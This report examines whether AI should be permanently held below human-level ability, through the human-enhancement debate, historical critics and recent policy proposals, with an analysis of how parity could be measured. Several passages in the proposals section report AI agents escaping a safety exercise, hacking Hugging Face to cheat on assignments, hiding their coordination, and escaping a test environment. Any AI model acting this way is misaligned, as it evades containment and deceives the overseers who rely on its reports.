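# Should humanity deliberately keep AI below human-level ability?

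## The question and the enhancement debate behind it

Most people who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) give safety as their reason. A powerful system might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. On this view, the limits could be lifted once the danger was removed. A smaller group of arguments, some older than the field of AI, supports keeping AI below the general cognitive ability of humans for moral reasons, even if engineers learn how to make it safe.

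Suppose a laboratory knows how to build a system that outdoes people at nearly every kind of mental work. It would diagnose illness better than the best doctors, draft better laws than any parliament, and write better novels than people do. Suppose the laboratory can also prove, to the satisfaction of everyone who checks, that the system will do what people ask and harm nobody. Would there still be a reason never to build it?

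No laboratory can offer such a proof today. Imagining one is useful because people usually raise worries about danger and worries about human standing together, and it is hard to tell which of the two their argument depends on. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes mostly about war, catastrophe and loss of control. But he adds that even if a superhuman AI treated people well, "the future would belong to it, not us", a concern that would remain even if a laboratory had the proof.

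### Kinds of limit

A capability ceiling is a rule that no AI system may exceed a stated level of ability, however safe or useful it is. The level in dispute is human parity, at which an AI system matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, is well above that level. A permanent ceiling at parity would still rule out the laboratory's machine in five hundred years.

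Several milder policies can be mistaken for a permanent limit on AI ability. A pause halts development for a time and leaves open what happens afterwards. Pacing slows the growth of AI capability without setting a final limit, so human-level AI still arrives, only later. A conditional prohibition is a ban that lapses once stated conditions hold, such as proof of safety and public consent. Aguirre's proposal is a conditional prohibition, although its title sounds final. He wants governments to "close the gates" to autonomous, general, smarter-than-human AI, but he allows that humanity may "eventually choose to develop yet more powerful and more sovereign systems" when it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

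A permanent ceiling on AI ability could initially use the same statute and inspectors as a conditional pause. However, proof of safety would be a reason to lift the pause but not the ceiling, which makes the ceiling much harder to defend.

### The enhancement debate

Philosophers have already argued at length about whether to allow beings more capable than ordinary people, though they had humans in mind. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and human cloning suddenly looked possible. Over the next dozen years or so, a debate developed about human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's abilities above the normal range rather than to cure disease. The proposals included drugs for attention and memory, the genetic design of children, and much longer lives. Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist, predicted in *Remaking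 Eden* (1997) that families who bought better genes for their children might eventually become a separate species from families who could not afford them.

In that debate, a bioconservative is someone who believes that enhancement threatens goods tied to human nature and wants to restrict it. The label covered people with little else in common. Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared for human dignity, while the philosopher Michael Sandel feared that parents would stop seeing their children as gifts. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American health lawyer George Annas worried more about whether people could continue to live as free equals who direct their own lives.

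Transhumanists, who favour using technology to move beyond present human limits, took the other side, as did some liberal bioethicists who did not share that aim. Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The bioethicists John Harris, Julian Savulescu and Allen Buchanan argued that parents already try to improve their children through schooling and diet, and that a better memory is good for a person however it comes about. They also suspected that their opponents were simply attached to things as they are. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord developed that suspicion into the reversal test, in which someone who opposes raising a quantity considers whether lowering it would be better. If they oppose that too, they have to explain why the present amount is the right one.

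The enhancement debate mixed two questions. The first was what enhancement would do to the enhanced person. The second was whether much more capable people would still accept ordinary people as equals, and whether ordinary people would still think their own efforts worth making. Bill Joy (2000) raised the second worry in *Why the future doesn't need us*, writing that if people used genetic engineering to turn themselves into "several separate and unequal species", they would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. The same worry applies to more capable beings that are not human or even biological, such as AI.

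### When the more capable being is a machine

Only some of the arguments about human enhancement apply to machines. Much of the case against enhancement concerned the person being enhanced, above all the child who never agreed to a design that others chose. Building a capable machine alters nobody's body, so those objections don't apply, and only the arguments about bystanders remain. The case for permission is also weaker, because defenders of enhancement relied on people's rights over their own bodies and reproduction, and a right to build a very capable machine is closer to freedom of research or trade. Defenders also answered concerns about inequality by proposing to offer the enhancement to everyone. But giving everyone access to a superior machine spreads its benefits without narrowing the gap between human and machine ability.

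An enhanced person would plainly have moral status, meaning that their interests or rights count for their own sake, but a machine might not. If machines have no moral status, keeping them below the human level wrongs none of them, and the only ones who lose are the people who would have gained from better machines. The old fear of a higher caste with higher rights would then not apply to the machines themselves, though it might apply to their owners. If machines can have moral status, the question is harder, because declining to create a being does not usually wrong it, but stunting one that already exists might.

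The biggest difference between AI and human enhancement is that AI can be copied. An enhanced child takes twenty years to grow up and then does one job at a time, while a trained AI model is a file, and anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of it at once. Joy, who was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, based his warning on this feature, writing that a bomb goes off once, "but one bot can become many". He was concerned with physical destruction, but copying also affects the moral arguments. Critics of enhancement mostly pictured a superior minority, whom the ordinary majority might outvote or avoid, whereas machines at or just above human level could outnumber the people in an occupation soon after the first of them worked. This strengthens the case for worrying about AI that matches human ability, well short of superintelligence. It also exposes a weakness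 in the proposed remedy, because capping the ability of each system doesn't limit the number of systems.

### Earlier calls to limit machines

The idea of forbidding machines to become too advanced is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, published an article called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew out of the article, describes a country that has destroyed its own advanced machinery. A scholar there had persuaded the country that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had and would eventually supplant humanity. He feared the speed at which machines were changing, not the machines then in use. He reports that some of his contemporaries were willing to live as the machines' domestic animals, since a sensible master feeds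 his animals well. He calls that future dishonourable and wants nothing to do with people who can accept it.

The moral objection that applies even if machines treat people kindly was already in print in 1872, in Butler's Erewhon. The book also showed the objection's main difficulty, which is deciding which machines to ban. The Erewhonians agreed to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they reached after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. Butler also had a second Erewhonian argue the opposite, that machines are merely extra limbs for the people who use them, and readers have never been sure how seriously he meant any of it.

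Joseph Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany with his family at thirteen, was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that held simple conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a person typed and turning the sentence back as a question. He was startled by how quickly people grew attached to it, and some psychiatrists proposed using such programs on patients. He responded with the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes its central claim, that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". Weizenbaum goes further in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, where he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and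 may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum's limit is moral and permanent, and it does not depend on concerns about safety. It restricts the tasks machines are given rather than their ability. Weizenbaum thought that people know some things only through having a human body, and others only because other human beings have treated them as one of their own. On this view, a machine without that history should not serve as a judge, however intelligent it is. The same reasoning would allow a brilliant machine that only flew aeroplanes.

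Weizenbaum did want to stop some research outright. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, summarises a text in which Weizenbaum names two kinds of project to refuse: those that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as wiring an animal's brain to a computer, and those with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Speech recognition now runs on ordinary phones. Weizenbaum admitted that these judgments had "no moral force except on myself", which is also why disgust is a poor basis for law.

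Joy's essay, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, reached a far larger audience. He expected computing power to reach the human level by about 2030 and thought a self-copying robot species might follow. He argued that such machines, together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), would let small groups do harm that had once taken a state. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which later treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published on the transhumanist site Extropy.org within weeks, dismissed the proposal as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring everyone who had thought about the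 matter before him.

Joy's stated case is about the danger of extinction, and it would no longer hold if that danger went away. But the passage that first disturbed him is about dependence and lost freedom. He found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and discovered only on turning the page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy calls Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski imagines people handing over one decision after another to machines because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. He also imagines a society where the machines stay under control and a benevolent elite keeps everybody healthy and occupied. People in such a society might be happy, he writes, but they would not be free. This second scenario bears directly on the laboratory's case because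 nothing has gone wrong with the machines, but Joy never built a separate argument on it.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1989) predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that world politics would come to center on which species should be dominant. Hal Finney (1997) described the Cosmists and Terrans to a mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. De Garis gave the full account in *The Artilect War*, a 2005 book, and in a later paper with the same title. He divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects) vastly beyond human ability, Terrans, who want to prevent it, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. He expects the public to ask, among other questions, whether humanity should "place an upper limit on robot and artificial brain intelligence", which is nearly the same question this report asks.

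His Terrans answer it mainly from fear for their lives. They argue that artilects might come to regard people as pests and would be too complex to predict. Their only argument that isn't about survival is a visceral horror at seeing one's own children turn into something alien. De Garis expected the quarrel to end in a war with billions of dead, but he got that figure by extending a curve of war deaths forward from Napoleon, and there is no reason to trust it. He also reports that audiences at his talks split between 60/40 and 40/60 when he asked them to vote on building artilects. His question included the risk that artilects would wipe out humanity, so the votes are weak evidence of how people would regard a safe one.

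In his scheme, Terrans oppose the Cyborgs too, since an advanced Cyborg would hardly differ from an artilect. This detail matters more than the war because it makes the limit on machines and the ban on human enhancement a single rule. Anyone who defends a ceiling on AI because they see superior ability itself as the problem has to say whether the ceiling would also apply to people.

### What an argument for a permanent ceiling must show

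None of these writers gives a complete argument for keeping AI below human level forever. Such an argument would have to establish four things.

1. *Capability itself threatens the value.* The harm has to come from the machine's being more able than people. If workers lose their bargaining power because one company owns the system, the cause is ownership. Weizenbaum's machine judge fails here, since he would object to a dull one just as much.
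2. *The threat begins at human parity.* De Garis wrote about minds trillions of trillions of times above the human level. Harm from such minds would justify a limit somewhere, possibly a very long way up. A defender of the human level has to show that something of moral importance happens there, or else has drawn the line as the Erewhonians drew theirs.
3. *The threat never lapses.* It has to survive proof of safety, better institutions, the informed consent of the public and plain habituation. When Joy took his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. A permanent ceiling needs a reply to Hillis: either people would not get used to it, or their getting used to it would be part of the harm.
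4. *No milder measure would do.* Societies could reserve certain offices for human beings, as Weizenbaum wanted, or spread the ownership of machines more widely. They could build what Aguirre calls "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable so long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. If any of these would protect the value, a ceiling gives up the benefits of abler machines for nothing.

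A defender of the ceiling could fairly object that hardly any law meets such a standard. Legislatures act on the evidence they have and repeal laws later, and nobody asks them to prove that a speed limit will always be right. This is a good objection to the third condition, but accepting it changes the proposal. A ban that legislators expect to revisit when circumstances change is a conditional prohibition, even if they never write the conditions down. Arguments that fail one of the other conditions also support a different proposal. An argument that establishes everything except the threshold supports a ceiling at some other level, and one that fails only to rule out milder measures supports whichever of those measures would work.

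## The ceilings that have been proposed

Most people who have proposed limits on AI ability wanted to prevent a disaster, and few were trying to meet those four conditions. Their open letters, bills and company policies are still the best guide to what a ceiling might look like in practice, though they differ on what to cap, where to set the cap and under what conditions to lift it.

### Human limits built into the machine

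In *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed designing human weaknesses into machines. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that can handle the full range of human mental work. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match what a human can do.

Alan Turing's 1950 test asks a judge to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation alone. Turing noticed that quick, faultless arithmetic would give the machine away, so he suggested that it make deliberate mistakes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed similar handicaps for safety. They surveyed the limits of human thought, recommended which ones to copy, and added caps on the machine's computing power and memory. People should find it easier to control a machine with no more computing power and memory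 than they have.

A ceiling at human parity on every task would take away abilities that machines already have. Pocket calculators beat people at arithmetic, and today's language models read faster and know more languages than any person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy avoided this problem by handicapping AI only on certain tasks, which they chose with safety in mind. Someone worried about human dignity might choose different tasks, and handicap novel-writing before arithmetic.

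### Bans with a way out

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a limit on a combination of three properties instead of a level on a single scale. He thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which of their abilities. He instead defines AGI by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A program that beats everyone at Go is intelligent but not general, and a chatbot that needs a person to check each step is general but not very autonomous. A system crosses his line when it has all three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans. He chose this combination because it makes people so effective, and a machine that had it could replace them wholesale.

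To enforce this limit, he wants governments to cap the computation companies use to train and run AI systems. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from that liability, and regulation would increase with risk.

His limit is less strict than the essay's title suggests. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre (2025) separates developments that governments must prohibit from those they must manage. The prohibited kind is "primarily" a runaway to superintelligence. He places general and powerful AI systems, which he says already exist, in the managed kind, where he expects many grey areas. So the firmest part of his ban starts somewhere above human parity, with looser rules around parity itself,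 which complicates citing him in support of a ceiling at the human level.

He would let companies build Tool AI, which he expects to transform medicine, science and education. He would also allow developers to join tools into larger systems, as long as people oversaw the whole. He sets no limit on how good a tool may be at its job, provided its makers can control it to a matching degree. A Tool AI could therefore diagnose illness better than any doctor, which would not satisfy someone who thinks being outdone by AI is itself the harm.

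His three properties have also moved closer together. In March 2025 he could say that autonomy lagged behind the other two. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination. If general models are now this autonomous, a rule against combining all three properties may have to cover systems already in use.

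Besides war and loss of control, Aguirre warns of mass disruption and the concentration of power in a few companies. He says that many of these dangers would remain even if engineers could make AI reliably do what people want, and he is probably right about power. By the first condition, though, that is a complaint about who owns the machines. His remark that superhuman AI would be a "replacement species" is closer to a moral objection, but he doesn't treat it as final. He would one day permit stronger systems, which might be "wise and powerful benefactors" if humanity as a whole chose to build them, rather than companies and nations drifting into it by racing. Butler's Erewhonian scholar would have disagreed, because he thought it dishonourable to live well under kind machines.

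The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. This ceiling is again well above parity with humans. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. A draft treaty that followed in November 2025 would pursue a similar aim by limiting training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

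The preamble to the Statement lists the loss of dignity and freedom among the risks, along with human extinction, but neither condition for lifting the prohibition mentions dignity or freedom. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, the prohibition would end, even if superintelligence then harmed human dignity. The moral reasons can still have an effect through the second condition, because a public that objected on grounds of dignity could withhold its consent indefinitely. The ban could then last for centuries without anyone having made it permanent. But a later generation used to capable machines could drop it at once, as Hillis expected people to do.

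### Bans without one

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed both kinds of measure. His March bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would pause the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. In September, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

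They announced the bill on 3 September, before releasing the full text, and unveiled it on 23 September. It would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need the department's approval to release such systems. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

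The two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have not been consistent about where the permanent ban begins. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, uses the phrase "surpass human intelligence". The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, reported that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds".

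A reporter may have shortened the definition, or the sponsors may have redrafted it between the two dates. A ban on machines that "match" human ability would cover those at the human level, while a ban on machines that "exceed" it would allow them. Under either wording, the bill uses "superintelligence" for machines far less capable than those the word usually describes.

The word "match," applied to a broad range of tasks, may also cover AI systems that people use every day. Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that general-purpose systems had already reached parity with typical humans on a wide variety of tasks, and they have improved a great deal since. Under a strict reading of the summary, existing products might have to be turned over to the department for destruction. Casar evidently does not intend this, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully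 of medical breakthroughs.

The bill also has triggers that don't depend on comparing machines with people. A system counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. A system of quite modest ability can deceive people, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing. These clauses make sense as a list of dangers but would be odd in a rule meant to protect human standing.

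The sponsors' reasons are about danger too. Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban those "too powerful to control". Casar also lists freedom among the things at risk. Sanders says that people throughout the world must determine the future, but in context he is objecting to a few companies deciding for everyone. One of the bill's supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which stops short of endorsing a permanent one. Congress can pass a permanent law for a temporary reason, but if engineers solved the problem of control, opponents could cite the sponsors' own reasons when asking Congress to repeal the ban.

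That is unlikely to come up soon. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed his own bill, but the government has refused to back it. Backbench MPs' bills seldom become law without the government's help, so his is no more likely to pass.

### Limits that move

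People inside the AI industry began to discuss limits of their own in the autumn of 2026. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders, said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become. Newton thought this could effectively ban superhuman AI, depending on how far the companies took it. The speakers gave few details and the conference rules prevented him from naming them, so he could report only the general mood.

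OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles, which are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers must show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts unseen text, as a common yardstick.

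A limit on how much smarter than people AI may be would still let AI improve as people do. Suppose the rule allowed AI to be twice as capable as people on some agreed scale. If people then became more capable, through better tools, drugs or genetic engineering, AI could advance by twice as much. Human enhancement, which bioconservatives feared as a threat to equality, would become a way to get more powerful AI permitted. The rule would never hold AI at the human level, because it would allow AI to be smarter than people.

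Altman and Brockman also give a reason beyond accidents and misuse. They want to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future", and they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. Joy feared a similar loss in Kaczynski's second scenario, where the machines behave as intended and people are comfortable but not free. But Altman and Brockman treat control as something better monitoring can secure, so their limit loosens as monitoring improves. Joy worried that people could lose their freedom even when the machines were well monitored.

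Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment that reuses OpenAI's title, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since requiring companies to prove their safeguards before each step could hold them back for years if an independent body judged the proof. But until that body exists, Downes's description is accurate enough. There is better evidence that OpenAI means it in the company's decision to pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI says it lost ground to its competitors as a result.

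Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would limit the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. He wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

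On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and place outside evaluators among their staff. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and slow the advance of the most capable models. He again rejected a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believed that companies could build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely, but mentioned no other discovery that would make it stop.

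As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was appalled by the 14 days. He had already compared Amodei to a driver somewhere near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow down when he ought to stop.

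Arithmetic partly supports this complaint. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Under the voluntary measure, six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, far short of the extra year or two for safety research that Amodei hoped for in September. Under the legal version, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. Häggström's main objection remains, because delays don't stop AI from eventually reaching the point where it becomes dangerous. Amodei would have to answer that safety researchers will have found that point by then.

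Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time, but that researchers can now use it to study models that actually deceive and cheat. This reasoning doesn't apply to a permanent ceiling, which isn't meant to buy time.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it caps | Level | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy | Chosen abilities, computing power and memory | Human | As long as safety requires | Safety |
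| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Most capable humans | Until humanity is ready and chooses to go on | Loss of control, concentrated power, replacement of people |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Well above all humans | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Safety, with freedom and dignity also named |
| Sanders and Casar | Broadly capable or dangerous systems | Human parity or just above it | Permanently | Loss of control |
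| OpenAI | The gap between AI and people | Not stated | Loosens with better safeguards and abler people | Human control of the future |
| Amodei | The rate of progress | None | A wait after each new model | Safety |

Most of these limits would end or move once certain conditions were met, and the explicit conditions concern safety and consent. Only Sanders and Casar propose a ban worded as permanent, and their stated reason would no longer apply if people learned to control the machines. Some proposals include other reasons, such as Aguirre's fear of replacement, the Statement's mention of dignity and OpenAI's concern for human agency. To support a permanent ceiling at the human level, such a reason would have to justify limiting even a machine everyone knew to be safe, but the proponents give each reason only a few lines and do not argue that it would.

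## What "human level" means and how it could be measured

A law that kept AI below human level would need a way to tell which machines had reached it. It would have to specify which humans to compare them with, which tasks to test, and how to classify a machine that does some tasks very well and others very badly. Depending on those choices, the law could ban even pocket calculators, which outperform people at arithmetic, or allow every AI system on sale in late 2026.

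### Whose level

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, worked without human hints but could search the web and run its own code. It got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

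Whether that is above human level depends on which humans the model is compared with. The median adult could not begin any of these problems. The specialist who contributed a problem already had an answer to it, so the model roughly matched that specialist's accuracy. But Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, which would put the model above every individual alive. As a group, though, the contributors had answers to all 50 problems.

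Writers on human-level AI differ on which humans to compare it with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and explicitly rejects the combined knowledge of all such adults as the standard. Aguirre uses the most capable humans. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill refers to "human cognitive performance" without specifying which humans.

Even "the best person alive" is ambiguous, because nobody is the best at everything. A ceiling set at the best human in each field would allow a machine that matched the top chess player, the top surgeon and the top novelist, and such a machine would be more capable overall than any human who has ever lived. A ceiling at the median adult would be too restrictive. It would forbid a medical reference program that contained more anatomy than most people know, and a program that contained less would be of little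 use.

Tools also complicate the comparison. People do mental work with paper, libraries and spreadsheets, and it would be odd to test them without any of these. But many now use AI too. One of the physics problems would once have taken the few qualified experts several days, and an expert with an AI agent can now solve it quickly. If "human level" includes help from AI, it rises with every new model, and the ceiling would never restrict a model, because a person could always submit the model's answer. The ceiling therefore has to be based on what people can do without AI, or at least without recent AI.

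The highest standard is humanity as a whole, and in parts of mathematics AI has already passed it. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was then proved with AI in November 2026. That proof spooked many people in the AI industry, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). Mathematicians might have solved both problems eventually, and the machines relied on centuries of human mathematics, but generations of mathematicians had tried and failed.

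### Adding up uneven abilities

After legislators choose whose level to use, they still have to combine a machine's strengths and weaknesses into a single verdict on whether it exceeds the ceiling. That verdict has to cover both depth, or how well a system does a given task, and breadth, or how many tasks it can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that a 2023 framework called "Levels of AGI" kept the two separate.

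Suppose a system's ability in domain *i* is *a*ᵢ and the chosen human level there is *h*ᵢ. The ratio *r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / *h*ᵢ equals 1 at parity, and a ratio of 2 means twice the human level. "Below human parity" could then mean any of these:

- *The strict rule:* no domain may be above 1.
- *The average rule:* the average of all the ratios must be below 1.
- *The one-gap rule:* at least one important domain must be below 1.

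Calculators already break the strict rule, so it could apply only to a list of chosen domains.

The average rule seems more reasonable except when one ratio is very large. A machine could be half as good as people in nine domains and a million times faster at the tenth, arithmetic. Its average ratio would be about 100,000, so the rule would ban it even though it is worse than people at nearly everything. The obvious fix is to count every ratio above 1 as 1. The machine's average then falls to 0.55, which seems right. But the capped average can reach 1 only if a machine at least matches people in every domain, so the capped rule forbids the same machines as the one-gap rule does when all domains count as important.

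The ratios are also unreliable. A system can do twice as many sums an hour as a person, but calling it "twice as good a novelist" is meaningless. Most AI tests report the share of tasks a system completes, which is of little help in judging how far above the human level it is.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that answered 49 of the 50 physics problems. GPT-6 Astra can outdo every living physicist at calculation across the whole field and still fall short of an ordinary freelancer on about four jobs in five.

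AI did worse at inventing ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

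Treating these results as rough ratios to expert ability gives 0.98 for physics calculations, 0.41 for freelance work and 0.15 for inventing training methods. Their average is 0.51, comfortably below parity. Now add mathematics. Nobody knows what ratio to give a machine for proving something no human could prove. A 2 would bring the average of the four to 0.89, and a 3 would bring it to 1.14. The average rule would therefore allow or ban the best AI of 2026 according to a number somebody made up. (The figures also come from different models, so they describe the state of the art and not any single system.)

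| Human level chosen | No domain above 1 | Average below 1 | At least one important domain below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Broken | Probably broken | Unclear |
| Expert in each field | Broken | Depends on the scoring | Still holds |
| Best person in each field | Broken | Depends on the scoring | Still holds |
| Humanity together, so far | Broken | Probably holds | Still holds |

The one-gap rule is the only one that today's best systems clearly satisfy when compared with experts, but it is very permissive. A machine could surpass all of humanity at science, law, persuasion and war and still be legal if it were poor at inventing training methods. Developers could deliberately leave one weakness in place, much as Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested for safety, and a customer could then connect two legal systems so that each made up for the other's weakness. The rule's effect depends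 on which domains count as important, which depends on the purpose of the ceiling. If the aim is to protect self-government, political judgment and persuasion matter more than physics.

The gap may not last long either. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months.

### Speed and copies

All three rules compare one machine with one person. Suppose a model has exactly the median adult's ability in every domain, so that every ratio is 1. The strict rule allows it. The other two do not, but they would if it became very slightly worse at one thing. Now suppose the model runs at 50 times human speed and its owner runs 100,000 copies:

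1 × 50 × 100,000 = 5,000,000

The copies do the work of five million people, though no copy is smarter than the median adult. Five million is an underestimate because it assumes that each copy works only about 40 hours a week, like a full-time employee. Copies that ran for all 168 hours would do the work of 21 million employees, and a single copy would complete a forty-year career's work in about ten weeks.

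The speed and the number of copies are assumptions, but the physics test shows how cheap this kind of work has become. At $3 each, 100,000 such problems would cost $300,000. If each took an expert a full working day, one person would need about 400 years to do them all.

Five million median adults might not produce one great mathematical proof between them, however long they tried. But they would disagree with one another and catch some of each other's mistakes, while copies of a single model tend to make the same ones. So the comparison works best for jobs that divide into many separate pieces, such as answering letters, checking accounts or writing to every voter in a country. Much paid work and much political campaigning can be divided this way.

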